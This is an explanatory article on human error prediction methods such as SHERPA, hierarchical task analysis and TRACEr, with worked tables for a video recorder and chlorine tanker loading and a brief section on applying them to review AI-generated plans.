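# SHERPA, HEIST, TAFEI and related techniques for predicting errors in task sequences, and their use on AI-generated plans

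## What error prediction techniques do and the task breakdown they start from

In human error identification, an analyst predicts which errors a person could make at each step of a task, before anyone carries it out. The analyst starts from a written breakdown of the task and notes what could go wrong at each step, what would follow, and whether a later step would let the person notice and correct the mistake. These notes usually go in a table that also proposes a remedy for each error, such as a relabelled button or an extra check. Most of the techniques date from the 1980s and 1990s. They come largely from nuclear power and chemical processing, and analysts have since used them in aviation, air traffic control, naval operations and consumer product design.

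### Prediction, investigation and probability

In error prediction, an analyst starts from a task and a device, or perhaps only a drawing of the device, and reasons forward to failures that have not happened yet. Accident investigators instead reason back from a known outcome to its causes. Stanton and Baber call this backward method the "autopsy" approach in *Error by design*, an article on predicting the errors people will make with everyday products. They had heard of manufacturers whose only strategy for analysing errors was to keep a list of customer complaints. They want prediction to supplement such records, which begin only after people start using the product.

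Stanton and Baber argue that a list of predicted errors need not be endless, because an analyst who knows the activity and the product can name the main types. The aim is to catch the most likely or most annoying errors rather than all of them. The pair have some evidence that the number of types is limited. In a set of more than 300 interactions between people and machines, the first 20 contained 90 per cent of the error types, and no new type appeared after the 75th. Machines that sell tickets or chocolate allow few kinds of error, though, and the count could be very different for an open-ended job such as finding a fault in a chemical plant.

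In practice, the list stays short because analysts include only credible errors, meaning those that the analyst, or somebody who knows the work well, judges could really happen at that step. Nobody measures credibility, and Salmon, Stanton and Walker (2003) report in *Human Factors Design Methods Review* that different analysts often predict different errors for the same task with the same technique. They add that one analyst may decide differently on another occasion, and they see this variation as a reason for less confidence in any single set of predictions.

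Calculating the probability of an error is a separate job from identifying which errors could occur. An analyst who uses HEART (the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, from 1986) assigns the task to a predefined category, such as a totally unfamiliar task performed at speed with no real idea of the likely consequences. Each category has a probability of error. The analyst then picks out conditions that make errors more likely, such as too little time to detect and correct a mistake, rates how far each one applies on a scale from 0 to 1, and uses a formula to combine the values into a single number. Safety engineers need such numbers to assess the risk of a whole plant, and they used HEART in this way for the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England. The numbers are less useful to a designer. A figure of one in a hundred for "start the pump" doesn't show whether operators will press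 the wrong button, press the right one too late or forget to press it, and each of those errors needs a different remedy. Error identification techniques list the possible errors, and analysts who also rate their likelihood mostly use low, medium or high.

### An operator's error as a designer's error

During the Second World War, the term "pilot error" appeared increasingly often in accident reports. According to *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology* (Roscoe, 1997), in 1943, before any of the error prediction techniques existed, the US Army asked Lieutenant Alphonse Chapanis, a psychologist at Wright Field in Ohio, why the crews of P-47, B-17 and B-25 aircraft so often retracted the wheels instead of the flaps after landing. Chapanis saw that the two controls were side by side and, in most cases, were identical toggle switches or nearly identical levers. On the C-47 the controls were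 apart and worked differently, and its copilots never retracted the wheels after landing. The wartime fix was to put a small rubber-tyred wheel on the end of the wheel control and a wedge-shaped end on the flap control. Roscoe writes that crews of the modified aircraft then stopped making the mistake.

Roscoe worked largely from memory and correspondence and gives no counts, so his "never" and "stopped" are anecdotal. *Alphonse Chapanis*, a short biography from the Association for Psychological Science, supports the core of the story and also describes identical B-17 switches placed next to each other. The argument depends on the C-47, because if carelessness had been the whole explanation, its crews should also have raised the wheels by mistake. Chapanis concluded that the pilots' errors were really errors of cockpit design. Stanton and Baber add that he proposed a second remedy, a landing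 gear switch that would not work once the aircraft was on the ground.

An analyst could have predicted this error before it damaged a bomber. With a list of the steps after landing, they could have checked "raise the flaps", asked whether the pilot might perform the right action on the wrong control, and seen from the panel that this was possible.

Engineers did not have formal techniques for asking such questions until several decades later. Salmon and colleagues trace the techniques to much larger accidents at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania (1979), the Bhopal pesticide plant in India (1984) and the Chernobyl reactor (1986), in all of which operators' errors played a part. Some of the work was already under way before these accidents. The chemical company ICI developed HAZOP in the late 1960s. In HAZOP, a team applies guidewords such as "Not done" or "Later than" to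 each step of a process. The first publication on SHERPA came out in 1986, the same year as the Chernobyl accident, and Whalley adapted HAZOP's guidewords to human error in 1988. In the 1990s Baber and Stanton applied error prediction to ticket machines and video recorders, and by 2003 Marshall and colleagues had built a technique for cockpits from a study of pilots' errors.

### Hierarchical task analysis

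Analysts need to know the steps in a task before they can predict what might go wrong at each one. Most use hierarchical task analysis (HTA), which breaks a goal down into sub-goals and steps and adds rules, called plans, for their order. Annett (2003), in *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, a chapter by one of the method's originators, dates it to the 1960s. Older time-and-motion studies suited repetitive manual work but did little for the steel and petrochemical industries, where automation had reduced physical effort and operators spent more effort on monitoring and deciding. Stanton (2006), in *Hierarchical task analysis*, reports that HTA had been in continuous use for over 30 years.

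Trainers often begin with boiling a kettle. The table follows the version that Salmon and colleagues print:

| Part of the task | Steps | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 Boil kettle | 1 to 5, below | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 1 Fill kettle | 1.1 Carry the kettle to the tap; 1.2 Open the tap; 1.3 Check level; 1.4 Close the tap; 1.5 Carry the kettle to the socket | 1.1, 1.2, 1.3; if full, 1.4, otherwise 1.3 again; then 1.5 |
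| 2 Switch kettle on | 2.1 Plug into socket; 2.2 Turn on power | 2.1, 2.2 |
| 3 Check water in kettle | No further breakdown | |
| 4 Switch kettle off | No further breakdown | |
| 5 Pour water | 5.1 Pick the kettle up; 5.2 Aim the spout; 5.3 Tip the kettle; 5.4 Put it back | 5.1, 5.2, 5.3, 5.4 |

Each item's number shows its place in the breakdown, so 5.2 is the second part of 5, and the overall goal is 0. The thirteen items with nothing beneath them are the task steps, which the analyst checks for errors. Forgetting to turn on the power at 2.2 is clearly a credible error. Taking the kettle to the wrong tap at 1.1 is hardly credible in a kitchen with one tap, but it might be in a laboratory with several.

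HTA begins with goals, whereas earlier methods began with lists of activities, and Annett treats this as the main difference between them. There may be several ways to reach the same goal, so a list of actions without their purposes can mislead, and an analyst can't use it to tell an error from a different but harmless way of doing the job. In Annett's scheme, every operation has a goal, an input (the circumstances that make the goal active), an action, and feedback that shows when the person has reached the goal. For step 1.4, the input is a full kettle, the action is turning the tap, and the feedback is that the water stops. Annett thinks people commonly underestimate problems with feedback, perhaps because they describe tasks as commands ("do x") rather than as states to reach ("achieve state x").

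The most common kind of plan is a fixed sequence, like the one for pouring. Other plans involve a choice that depends on circumstances. In Shepherd's analysis of a supermarket checkout, which Annett reproduces, the way the cashier enters a price depends on whether the goods are loose, the bar code is missing or the bar code fails to scan. Some goals require two operations at once, as when a warship's crew must keep scanning for submarines while classifying the contacts it already has.

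The kettle example also shows why the plans matter. Plan 1 contains a loop, so the person keeps checking the level until the kettle is full. Plan 0 has no loop, so read literally, it has the person look at the water once and then switch the kettle off, whether or not the water is boiling. An analyst checking the thirteen steps for errors would notice that someone might skip the look at step 3, but could easily miss that the breakdown contains no instruction to wait. To guard against such gaps, Annett recommends checking that the parts of each operation do not overlap and together cover the whole of it, reviewing the draft with people who know the work, and asking what might happen as well as what should.

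Any step could be broken down further, even to the movement of single fingers, so the analyst needs a rule for when to stop. In 1967, Annett and Duncan proposed stopping when the probability of failure (*p*) multiplied by the cost of failure (*c*) is acceptable. Spilling a little cold water at the tap is likely but does almost no harm, so "open the tap" can stay as it is. Missing the cup with boiling water happens less often but can scald someone, which would justify splitting "pour water" into four steps. Annett concedes that analysts often have no data and must estimate both numbers. The right level of detail also depends on who will do the task, since a complete novice may need far more than an experienced operator.

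Two competent people can produce different breakdowns of the same task. Salmon and colleagues cite a comparison of twelve human factors methods in which hierarchical task analysis (HTA) had acceptable validity but poor reliability. They also cite a study in which students with a few hours' training did not do entirely well even on a very simple task. Differences between breakdowns carry over into the error predictions, because an analyst who leaves out a step will not ask how it could fail.

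### Three ways to search the steps

Once analysts have the task breakdown, they can look for errors in three main ways. With SHERPA (the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach), they apply a fixed list of error modes, which are named ways for a step to fail, such as "operation omitted". With HEIST (the Human Error Identification in Systems Tool), they ask a series of questions about each step, for example whether the operator could act too early. With TAFEI (Task Analysis for Error Identification), they also map the states a device can be in and look for possible moves between states that lead away from the goal. TAFEI addresses Stanton and Baber's complaint that error analysis usually considers the device only in passing.

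SHERPA remains in use. Kayisoglu (2025), in *Task-based error analysis of ship biofouling inspection processes using SHERPA*, applied it to inspections for organisms that grow on ships, carried out by divers, by remotely operated vehicles and inside ballast tanks. The analysis broke the work into 41 tasks and found more than 30 types of error. Omitted checks and omitted actions were common in all three settings. Kayisoglu calls the study a theoretical application, so it shows that SHERPA can be applied to a new kind of work, but not whether inspectors make those errors. *Predicting and Preventing Human Error*, published by Human Reliability, a consultancy that sells such work, recommends SHERPA for the design of medical devices but also insists that designers combine the predictions with usability tests on real users.

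An AI-generated plan is a sequence of steps that an AI system proposes, to be carried out by the system itself, by other software or by people. For example, a request to move a database to a new server might produce this list: copy the records, check the copy, redirect the users, delete the original. Because the whole sequence is written down before anyone acts on it, a reviewer can look for errors in time to prevent them. A review at that point takes little effort, and it matters most for steps that nobody can undo, such as the final deletion. The reviewer could ask of "check the copy" what an analyst would ask of "check level" in the kettle task: what happens if this step is left out or done on the wrong object, and would anything later reveal the mistake? Unlike a task analysis, however, a bare list of actions may not state the goal of each step, the sign that the step has succeeded or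 what to do if the check fails, and the reviewer would have to supply these first.

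## How SHERPA lists what can go wrong at each step

David Embrey, a specialist in human reliability, presented SHERPA at a nuclear power conference in 1986. He meant it for process industries such as power generation, petrochemicals, and oil and gas extraction. Its fixed list of error modes prompts analysts to consider errors they would overlook if they simply asked themselves what could go wrong at a step.

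Salmon and colleagues divide the procedure into eight stages. In the first three, the analyst starts with an HTA, sorts each bottom-level step into one of five classes, and judges which error modes in that class are credible. This produces the list of possible errors. In the other five, the analyst fills in the rest of the table, from each error's consequence to its remedy.

### Five classes of step and 24 error modes

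Each step's class depends on what the person does. In an action step, the person does something to an object, such as turning on a tap. In a checking step, they compare something with what it should be, for example by making sure the milk is in date. In a retrieval step, they get information, such as the time of a train, from a screen, sign or manual. In an information communication step, they pass information to someone else, for example by telling a friend where to meet. In a selection step, they choose between alternatives, such as the programmes on a washing machine.

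Retrieval and checking are easy to confuse because a person may look at the same display for either purpose. A driver looking at the fuel gauge is retrieving information if the aim is to find out how much petrol is left, and checking if the aim is to confirm that the tank is full before setting off. The analyst therefore needs to know the goal of the step as well as the physical action, and the HTA should include that goal.

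Each class has its own error modes, and each mode has a code:

| Class | Code | Error mode | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | A1 | Operation too long or too short | Leaving a tea bag in the cup for ten minutes |
| | A2 | Operation mistimed | Putting the pasta in before the water boils |
| | A3 | Operation in wrong direction | Turning a tap further open when trying to close it |
| | A4 | Operation too little or too much | Adding a tablespoon of salt instead of a teaspoon |
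| | A5 | Misalign | Screwing a lid onto a jar at an angle |
| | A6 | Right operation on wrong object | Lighting the back ring when the pan is on the front one |
| | A7 | Wrong operation on right object | Pulling a door that opens with a push |
| | A8 | Operation omitted | Leaving the yeast out of bread dough |
| | A9 | Operation incomplete | Closing the fridge door only part of the way |
| | A10 | Wrong operation on wrong object | Switching off the freezer instead of turning up the fridge |
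| Checking | C1 | Check omitted | Not looking at the date on the milk |
| | C2 | Check incomplete | Reading the day but not the month |
| | C3 | Right check on wrong object | Reading the date on the carton next to it |
| | C4 | Wrong check on right object | Reading the price on the right carton |
| | C5 | Check mistimed | Reading the date after pouring the milk |
| | C6 | Wrong check on wrong object | Reading the price on the carton next to it |
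| Retrieval | R1 | Information not obtained | Setting off without looking up the train |
| | R2 | Wrong information obtained | Reading Sunday's timetable on a Monday |
| | R3 | Information retrieval incomplete | Finding the departure time but not the platform |
| Information communication | I1 | Information not communicated | Never telling the friend where to meet |
| | I2 | Wrong information communicated | Naming the wrong café |
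| | I3 | Information communication incomplete | Naming the café but not the time |
| Selection | S1 | Selection omitted | Starting the washing machine without choosing a programme |
| | S2 | Wrong selection made | Choosing a hot wash for wool |

Published versions of the list differ slightly. Salmon and colleagues omit the last word of I3 and print it as "Information communication", which makes it look like a class of errors rather than a single error. *Using SHERPA to Predict Design-Induced Error on the Flight Deck*, by Harris, Stanton and colleagues, gives the full name but misprints A6 as "right direction on wrong object".

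Many of the 24 error types on the list repeat the same few patterns. Every class includes an omission (A8, C1, R1, I1 and S1), and every class except selection also includes an incomplete version. A6, A7 and A10 cover acting on the wrong object, doing the wrong operation, and doing both at once, and C3, C4 and C6 do the same for checks.

Some modes also overlap. Someone who leaves the tap running too long (A1) also puts too much water in the kettle (A4), so two analysts could predict the same mistake but record different codes. The difference doesn't matter to a designer who wants to fix the kettle, but a researcher who compares the codes to measure how well the analysts agree would wrongly count it as a disagreement.

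### Deciding which modes are credible

Published accounts of SHERPA differ slightly on who decides whether an error is credible. Salmon and colleagues give the decision to a subject matter expert, while Harris and colleagues give it to the analyst. Stanton and Baber also give it to the analyst, but say the judgement is realistic only with an expert's help. Salmon's and Harris's groups require only that the error be possible. Taken literally, that would include almost any error, so analysts must in practice apply a stricter standard, which neither group defines.

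An analyst can rule out some error modes by looking at the equipment. Nobody can press an ordinary push button in the wrong direction or read the wrong gauge on a panel that has only one. To judge other modes, the analyst needs to know how people behave, which a drawing of the device doesn't show. The analysts in Harris and colleagues' study were engineers who did not work in aerospace, so the researchers gave them colour photographs of the cockpit controls and demonstrated an automatic landing on a home flight simulator before asking what pilots might get wrong.

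### The video recorder example

In his SHERPA chapter for Salmon and colleagues' review, Stanton illustrates the method with an analysis from his earlier work with Baber. The task is to set a home video recorder to tape a television programme that airs later.

The breakdown has 17 bottom-level steps. The user switches the recorder on, checks its clock, inserts a cassette and pulls down the front cover, then moves a timer selector and presses "program" and "on". The user picks the channel with an up button and a down button, presses "day", sets the start time and waits five seconds. The user then presses "off", sets the finish time, sets the timer, presses "time record" and lifts the cover.

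Five of these steps cover four of the five classes:

| Task step | Class | Modes judged credible | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 Check clock | Checking | C1, C2 | The user does not check the clock, or checks it incompletely |
| 1.3 Insert cassette | Action | A3, A8 | The user puts the cassette in the wrong way round, or not at all |
| 3.1 Set timer selector to "program" | Selection | S1 | The user does not move the selector |
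| 4.1.1 Press "channel up" | Action | A8 | The user does not press the button |
| 4.3 Set start time | Information communication | I1, I2 | The user enters no time, or the wrong time |

Inserting a cassette is an action, so the analyst has ten modes to consider at step 1.3. Stanton kept two, and his table does not list the other eight or explain why he left them out. A reader can't tell whether he considered a cassette pushed only part of the way in (A9) and ruled it out, or never thought of it. An analyst who expects others to review the work could avoid this problem by keeping the rejected modes in the table, with a brief reason beside each.

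The only error listed for step 4.1.1 is that the user fails to press the button. A user could also press it too many times (A4) or press the down button instead (A6). All of these mistakes leave the wrong channel selected, and Stanton's remedy is a keypad for entering the channel number directly. The keypad would replace both buttons, so the missing codes matter little here. They would matter more if pressing too often had a different result from not pressing at all, as it does on a drug pump control.

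The coding of step 4.3 is more surprising. The user sets the start time by operating a control on a machine, and the review's first example of an action is pressing a button. Yet Stanton coded the step as communication, which the review illustrates with talking to another party, and treated the recorder as that party. A good argument for his choice is that the step is meant to give the recorder the right time, and "wrong information communicated" describes a wrong time better than any of the ten action modes. But he applied this reasoning inconsistently, because the user also gives the recorder information when choosing the channel and the day, and he coded those steps as actions.

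The class assigned to a step affects which errors the analyst considers. A communication step has three error modes, including an incomplete entry such as hours without minutes. An action step has ten, and two of the extra modes look relevant to this recorder. The user might change the finish time while meaning to change the start time (A6), or enter the time at the wrong moment (A2), which is a reasonable concern because the machine requires a five-second wait straight afterwards. Neither error obviously fits a communication mode. Similarly, step 3.1 is classed as a selection, which has two modes, but it could arguably be an action, because moving a selector is physically very like pulling a switch, another of the review's examples of an action.

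An analyst could avoid some of these disputes by breaking the step down further. Setting the start time involves reading the time in a television listing, entering it, and looking at the display to see whether it is right. These are a retrieval, an action and a check, which together have 19 error modes. This makes the analysis longer, which Annett and Duncan's stopping rule would justify only if a wrong start time is likely enough and serious enough to matter.

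Stanton's full table contains no retrieval errors, although a user can hardly program a recorder without looking up when the programme starts. The lookup happens before the first step in the breakdown, so it was never analysed. Some of what the user must do appears only in the plans, which SHERPA does not test. To choose a channel, the user has to compare the number on the display with the one they want, but the breakdown treats this as a condition in plan 4 rather than a step. Similarly, under plan 1, a user who finds that the clock is wrong does an "extra task" that the breakdown doesn't describe. Setting the clock wrongly would spoil the recording just as surely as not checking it, but the breakdown has no step at which the analyst could have predicted that error.

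### Why the list of candidates grows so fast

Thirteen of the 17 video recorder steps have action codes, so the analyst has 130 action modes to consider. The clock check adds six modes, the selector two, and the start and finish times three each, for a total of 144 candidate errors. Stanton judged 21 of them credible, or about one in seven. The kettle task described earlier has eleven actions and two checks, which gives 122 candidates.

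The number is so large because the analyst goes through the same list at every step, whatever the earlier answers were. Almost any action can be left out, so the analyst judges omission credible at nearly every step. Twelve of Stanton's 21 credible errors are omissions (A8), including separate entries for failing to press "program", "on", "day", "off" and "time record". He later sorts all the predictions into six basic types, such as failing to wait and failing to press the buttons that confirm an entry. A designer may find the six types more useful than the 21 entries, but the analyst has to go through the steps to get them.

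SHERPA takes time to learn and apply. In a study of a car radio-cassette player, people new to the method needed about three hours of training, or about six if they also had to learn HTA, and then took 2 hours 40 minutes on average to analyse the device. Harris and colleagues praise SHERPA as exhaustive but call it repetitive and time-consuming. Hospital work can produce much longer lists of errors than a household device. Human Reliability describes a study of a cancer ward in which analysts found 109 potential errors in giving chemotherapy, most of them in carrying out the task.

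The fixed list supplies far more candidate errors than anyone needs, so the result depends heavily on how strictly the analyst applies the credibility test. A lenient analyst will keep errors that nobody ever makes, and Salmon and colleagues include unlikely predictions among the method's drawbacks. Stanton and Baber found some sign of this with a chocolate vending machine, where novices using SHERPA correctly predicted more errors than novices using TAFEI but also predicted more that did not occur. A strict analyst will have a shorter list but may strike out an error that somebody later makes. The right balance depends on how much harm a missed error would do, which is little for a video recorder and can be a great deal for chemotherapy.

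### The psychological mechanism that later versions dropped

In Embrey's original version, the analyst also named the psychological mechanism behind each error. Stanton and Baber describe the error mode as what happened and the mechanism as why it happened. They mention mechanisms such as failures to retrieve something from memory, poor perception and decision making, and problems in carrying out a movement.

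Salmon and colleagues report that SHERPA's developers have since removed the mechanism, but they do not explain why. Removing it probably leaves the analyst with less to guess. Someone watching a vending machine can see that a customer did not press a button, but not whether the customer forgot or misunderstood. Predictions about outward errors are therefore easier to compare with what people do. They also require less knowledge of psychology, which matters to Harris and colleagues because they want a method that test pilots and other non-specialists could use when certifying aircraft. Harris and colleagues still describe SHERPA as a psychologically based technique, although none of the modes they list refers to a mental process. A reviewer can therefore at least try the modes on a step that software will carry out, without first deciding whether software has anything like attention or memory.

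The loss is clearest when the analyst has to propose a remedy. Suppose the user completes every step except setting the timer at step 4.7. If they forgot, an on-screen reminder would help. If they believed that entering the times was enough, clearer labels would help. If they pressed too lightly, a switch with a firmer click would be better. All three users have made the same A8 error. Stanton's remedy is to separate the timer selector from the programming function, which should help a confused user but would do little for a forgetful one. He seems to have had a cause in mind without writing it down, so a colleague could not dispute it.

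Salmon and colleagues list SHERPA's lack of any account of mental processes as one of its disadvantages. Other techniques cover psychological mechanisms but require more work from the analyst. TRACEr, a technique for air traffic control, has eight classifications, including separate ones for the outward error, the internal error and the psychological mechanism.

In practice, SHERPA analyses can still cover causes. Human Reliability, Embrey's consultancy, includes why an error might happen among the things to assess at each step. It also describes an investigation into a near miss in which staff set up an arterial line, a tube placed in an artery, with the wrong flushing fluid. The investigators used SHERPA to identify how the task had gone wrong, and also reported the pressures that had made the error more likely.

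## SHERPA's columns for consequence, recovery, probability and remedy

After listing the credible errors, the analyst fills in the consequence, recovery, probability, criticality and remedy columns. Salmon and colleagues give a rule for each entry. The table below contains all 21 errors from Stanton's video recorder analysis, with rows merged where the entries match.

| Step | Predicted error | Consequence | Recovery | Probability | Critical | Remedy |
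|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Does not switch recorder on | Cannot proceed | Immediate | Low | No | Let any button switch it on |
| 1.2 | Does not check clock, or checks it incompletely | Clock may be wrong | None | Low | Yes | Clock that sets itself by radio |
| 1.3 | Inserts cassette wrong way round | Damage to recorder | Immediate | Low | Yes | Stronger mechanism |
| 1.3 | Does not insert cassette | Cannot record | Task 3 | Low | No | On-screen prompt |
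| 2 | Does not pull down cover | Cannot proceed | Immediate | Low | No | Remove cover |
| 3.1 | Does not move timer selector | Cannot proceed | Immediate | Low | No | Separate selector from programming |
| 3.2 | Does not press "program" | Cannot proceed | Immediate | Low | No | Remove this step |
| 3.3 | Does not press "on" | Cannot proceed | Immediate | Low | No | Label button "start time" |
| 4.1.1, 4.1.2 | Does not press channel up or down | Wrong channel | None | Medium | Yes | Keypad for channel number |
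| 4.2 | Does not press "day" | Wrong day | None | Medium | Yes | Calendar |
| 4.3, 4.6 | Enters no start or finish time | No programme recorded | None | Low | Yes | Analogue clock dial |
| 4.3, 4.6 | Enters wrong start or finish time | Wrong programme recorded | None | Low | Yes | Analogue clock dial |
| 4.4 | Does not wait five seconds | Start time not set | Step 4.5 | Low | No | Remove need to wait |
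| 4.5 | Does not press "off" | Cannot set finish time | Blank | Blank | No | Label button "finish time" |
| 4.7 | Does not set timer | No programme recorded | None | Low | Yes | Separate selector from programming |
| 4.8 | Does not press "time record" | No programme recorded | None | Low | Yes | Remove this step |
| 5 | Does not lift cover | Cover left down | Immediate | Low | No | Remove cover |

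### Consequence

The analyst should describe each error's consequences in full, because the later judgement of criticality depends on them. Stanton's entries are only a few words long, and some stop before any harm occurs. For failing to check a recorder's clock, he writes that the clock time may be incorrect. The harm comes later, and only if the clock is wrong, when the recorder starts at the wrong time and misses the programme. Skipping any other check likewise causes harm only if there was a fault to find. An entry such as "if the clock is wrong, the recorder tapes the wrong hour" would give a designer both the condition and the result.

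In *Quantitative and Qualitative Prediction of Human Error in Safety Assessments* (1992), Embrey, who originated SHERPA, described three kinds of consequence that an analyst should look for. A person may fail to achieve the goal, may fail and also cause some other harm, or may achieve the goal and cause harm anyway. In his example of the second kind, an operator sees the pressure in a reactor rising and tries to clear a blocked output line. The real cause is a heat-producing reaction set off by impurities, which continues while the operator works on the wrong problem. In his example of the third, the operator connects pipework in a way that achieves the goal, but an accident follows when somebody starts another process that uses the same pipes.

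Embrey thought that risk assessors had concentrated on simple failure to achieve the goal. Most entries in Stanton's table also describe such failures, either a lost recording or a user who can't continue. An analyst who asked only whether the recording would succeed could miss the error of leaving the cover down at step 5, which presumably doesn't affect the recording.

Each row also describes one error on its own, as if the person did everything else correctly. Embrey's main example, filling a road tanker with chlorine, shows why this can mislead. If the operator enters the wrong target weight at step 2.3, the weight alarm does not sound before the tanker overfills. If the operator fails to check the tanker during filling at step 3.2.2, the alarm should alert them, but only, in Embrey's words, "if correctly set". An operator who made both errors would have neither the check nor the alarm,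 and no row covers that combination.

Adding a row for every pair of errors would soon become unmanageable. Stanton's 21 errors form up to 210 pairs, and the 109 errors in the chemotherapy study described earlier form up to 5,886. Analysts could instead examine only the pairs in which one error disables the recovery from another. *State of science evolving perspectives on human error*, a review of the field, argues more broadly that researchers must move beyond individual errors to the failure of whole systems.

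### Recovery

If the person could correct the error at a later step, the analyst enters that step in the recovery column, and otherwise enters "None". Stanton also enters "Immediate", which the written rule does not mention, for seven errors that the user would notice straight away. He enters "None" for eleven errors and a later step or task for only two, and leaves one cell blank.

One of the two is the missing cassette, which Stanton expects the user to discover during task 3. None of the three steps in that task involves looking for a cassette. The recorder may not continue without one, but he doesn't explain. A reviewer could check the entry more easily if it included the sign that the user is supposed to notice.

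The recovery entry for the wrong-channel error has the opposite problem. Stanton enters "None", although a user who compared the display with the plan would see the mistake, unless that comparison was itself the error. The comparison is not a task step, so the analyst has no step number to enter.

A recovery entry also assumes that the person will do the later step correctly. In the chlorine example, the operator must attend the tanker while the last two to three tonnes go in. If the operator does not, Embrey expects recovery at step 3.2.5, when the operator cancels the final weight alarm. But in the row for that step, he predicts that the operator may mistake the final alarm for the initial one, gives the consequence as an overfilled tanker, and enters "No recovery". An analyst can find such weak points by looking up each recovery step's row and asking how that step could fail.

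Embrey also shows how much a recovery step can change the calculated risk. In a separate example, he estimates that a tank of flammable liquid will have a major release 0.032 times a year, or about once in 31 years. He then supposes that an operator could see liquid escaping and close the valve on the delivery truck, and that this would fail one time in ten, and he puts the new frequency at 0.0032 a year. That looks too low, because by his own figures about 0.002 releases a year come from causes other than truck unloading, which closing the valve would not affect. The total should be nearer 0.005, or once in 200 years.

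Even this figure holds only if the operator's failure to notice the leak is independent of the error that caused it. An operator who overfilled the tank while distracted might well miss the leak for the same reason. Embrey does tell analysts to consider working conditions when they judge whether recovery is likely, and he notes high time stress and many distractions for the chlorine task.

Noticing an error is also different from correcting it. Stanton gives "Immediate" recovery for a cassette inserted the wrong way round, but the user can't repair the damaged recorder by taking the cassette out. TRACEr, the air traffic control technique mentioned earlier, has separate questions for the two. Shorrock and Kirwan (2002), in *Development and application of a human error identification tool*, list four of each:

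| Detecting the error | Correcting the error |
|---|---|
| How did the controller become aware of it? | What did the controller do, such as reversing the action or changing the plan? |
| What was the medium, such as radio or a radar display? | How did this work in practice, such as by a turn or a climb? |
| Did anything make detection easier or harder? | Did anything make detection easier or harder? |
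| Were the aircraft still the required distance apart at that point? | Were the aircraft still the required distance apart at that point? |

The third question is the same in both lists, although the one on the right was presumably meant to ask about correction. Analysts use these questions for errors that have already happened. When they use TRACEr to predict errors, they state the recovery steps from their own judgement, much as they do in SHERPA. They could adapt the questions by asking how the person *would* become aware of the error and what they *could* do about it. Stanton would then have had to name the sign that alerts the user to the missing cassette.

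The last two questions also cover time, which SHERPA's recovery column leaves out. Shorrock and Kirwan used TRACEr to assess a proposal to reduce the minimum distance between aircraft in unregulated UK airspace from 5 to 3 nautical miles horizontally, from 5,000 to 3,000 feet vertically, or both. Most of the errors they predicted could already happen under the existing rules, but controllers would often have less time to notice and correct them. They judged the horizontal reduction the greater safety concern, and only the vertical reduction came into force, in December 2000. A SHERPA analyst might have named the same recovery steps for the old and new distances. In one chlorine row, Embrey does note that the operator has ten minutes to notice the alarm, but he puts this under consequences.

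Analysts have less research to draw on for recovery than for errors. Bove (2002), in a dissertation on air traffic management, found many classifications of the mechanisms behind errors but very little knowledge of how people detect and recover from them. One exception is Sellen's *Detection of Everyday Errors*, which classifies how people noticed nearly 600 slips and mistakes recorded in a diary study. Shorrock and Kirwan drew on Sellen's work for TRACEr. In nuclear safety, *Characterization of Recovery Human Action Mechanisms in Nuclear Power Plants* criticises existing methods for not specifically considering recovery as it happens in real plants.

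### Probability

The analyst rates the probability as low if nobody has ever known the error to happen, medium if it has happened before and high if it happens frequently. The rating is based on historical records, a subject matter expert or both. Stanton rates 17 errors as low, three as medium (those involving the two channel buttons and the day button) and none as high. He leaves one blank.

By the written rule, those 17 ratings would mean that nobody had ever been known to enter the wrong time on a video recorder or forget to switch it on, which is hard to believe. Stanton probably used "low" to mean "unlikely". The difference matters because a reader can't tell whether "low" means that somebody looked for the error and didn't find it, or that nobody looked.

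The problem is worse for a new task. Nobody has seen an error on it yet, so an analyst who followed the rule would rate every error as low, and the table would show the lowest probabilities for the tasks people know least about. The same is true of a plan that an AI system has just written. An expert can estimate probabilities from similar tasks, but the analyst should record which tasks those were, or enter "unknown" if there are none.

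Some later analysts have changed the probability scale. In *Neonatal nasogastric tube feeding in a low-resource African setting*, three researchers kept "never known to happen" as the definition of low. In *Predicting dispensing errors in community pharmacies*, seven participants in three focus groups used "hardly occurs" instead, which allows for an error that somebody has seen once or twice. In *The application of human reliability analysis to carpal tunnel decompression*, a hand operation, five surgeons defined low as less than 1 in 1,000, medium as up to 1 in 100, high as up to 1 in 50 and very high as anything above that.

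Numerical ratings are easier to challenge, but they require a lot of evidence. To be 95 per cent confident that an error happens less than once in 1,000 operations, somebody would have to observe about 3,000 operations without seeing it. The surgeons relied on published studies and consensus among themselves, so their lowest band is partly a matter of opinion.

SHERPA's rule also doesn't specify whether "frequently" means often per attempt or often per year. Embrey gives the example of a critical error that happens once in 10,000 loadings. If a company carries out 5,000 loadings a year across its sites, it can expect a major accident every two years.

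### Criticality

Criticality is a yes-or-no judgement, and Stanton marks critical errors with an exclamation mark. An error is critical if it would lead to a serious incident, typically one involving injury or substantial damage to the plant or product. The analyst must define "serious" before starting, to avoid moving the threshold after seeing which errors would be expensive to fix.

Stanton does not state his threshold for a critical error on the video recorder, but it must be much lower than a chemical plant's, because missing a television programme counts as critical. "Critical" therefore has meaning only within a single analysis, and the numbers of critical errors in two tables can't be compared without first comparing the thresholds.

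He marks 12 of the 21 errors as critical. These are the 11 errors with no recovery and the cassette inserted the wrong way round. This suggests that he considered recovery when judging criticality, although the rule refers only to the consequence. A missing cassette and an unset timer both leave the user without a recording, but he marks only the unset timer as critical. If he expected the user to notice the missing cassette and that recovery entry is wrong, a serious error would go unmarked. It is safer to judge criticality as though nobody will notice the error, and to use the recovery column to record whether somebody might.

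A yes or no judgement is quick but doesn't help a designer decide which of 12 critical errors to fix first. The pharmacy study therefore used three levels, from a barely noticeable effect to a potentially life-threatening one. The tube-feeding study also used three, from no risk of injury to a risk of serious injury or death. HET, a technique for cockpits, combines ratings of likelihood and criticality to pass or fail a control. *Human error identification and risk assessment in loading and unloading* studied a fuel terminal and filling station in Hamadan, Iran, and gave each error a risk number using a fuzzy inference system, which applies if-then rules to graded judgements. The researchers could then rank all the errors, but more precise numbers don't make the underlying judgements more certain.

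### Remedies

In the last column, the analyst proposes changes that would prevent the error or at least reduce its consequences. Salmon and colleagues describe this as structured brainstorming under four headings: equipment, training, procedures and organisation (including company policy and culture). Because some remedies are expensive, the analyst weighs them against the error's consequences, probability and criticality. The analyst also considers how well each remedy would prevent the incident and whether it is practical, worth the cost and acceptable to users.

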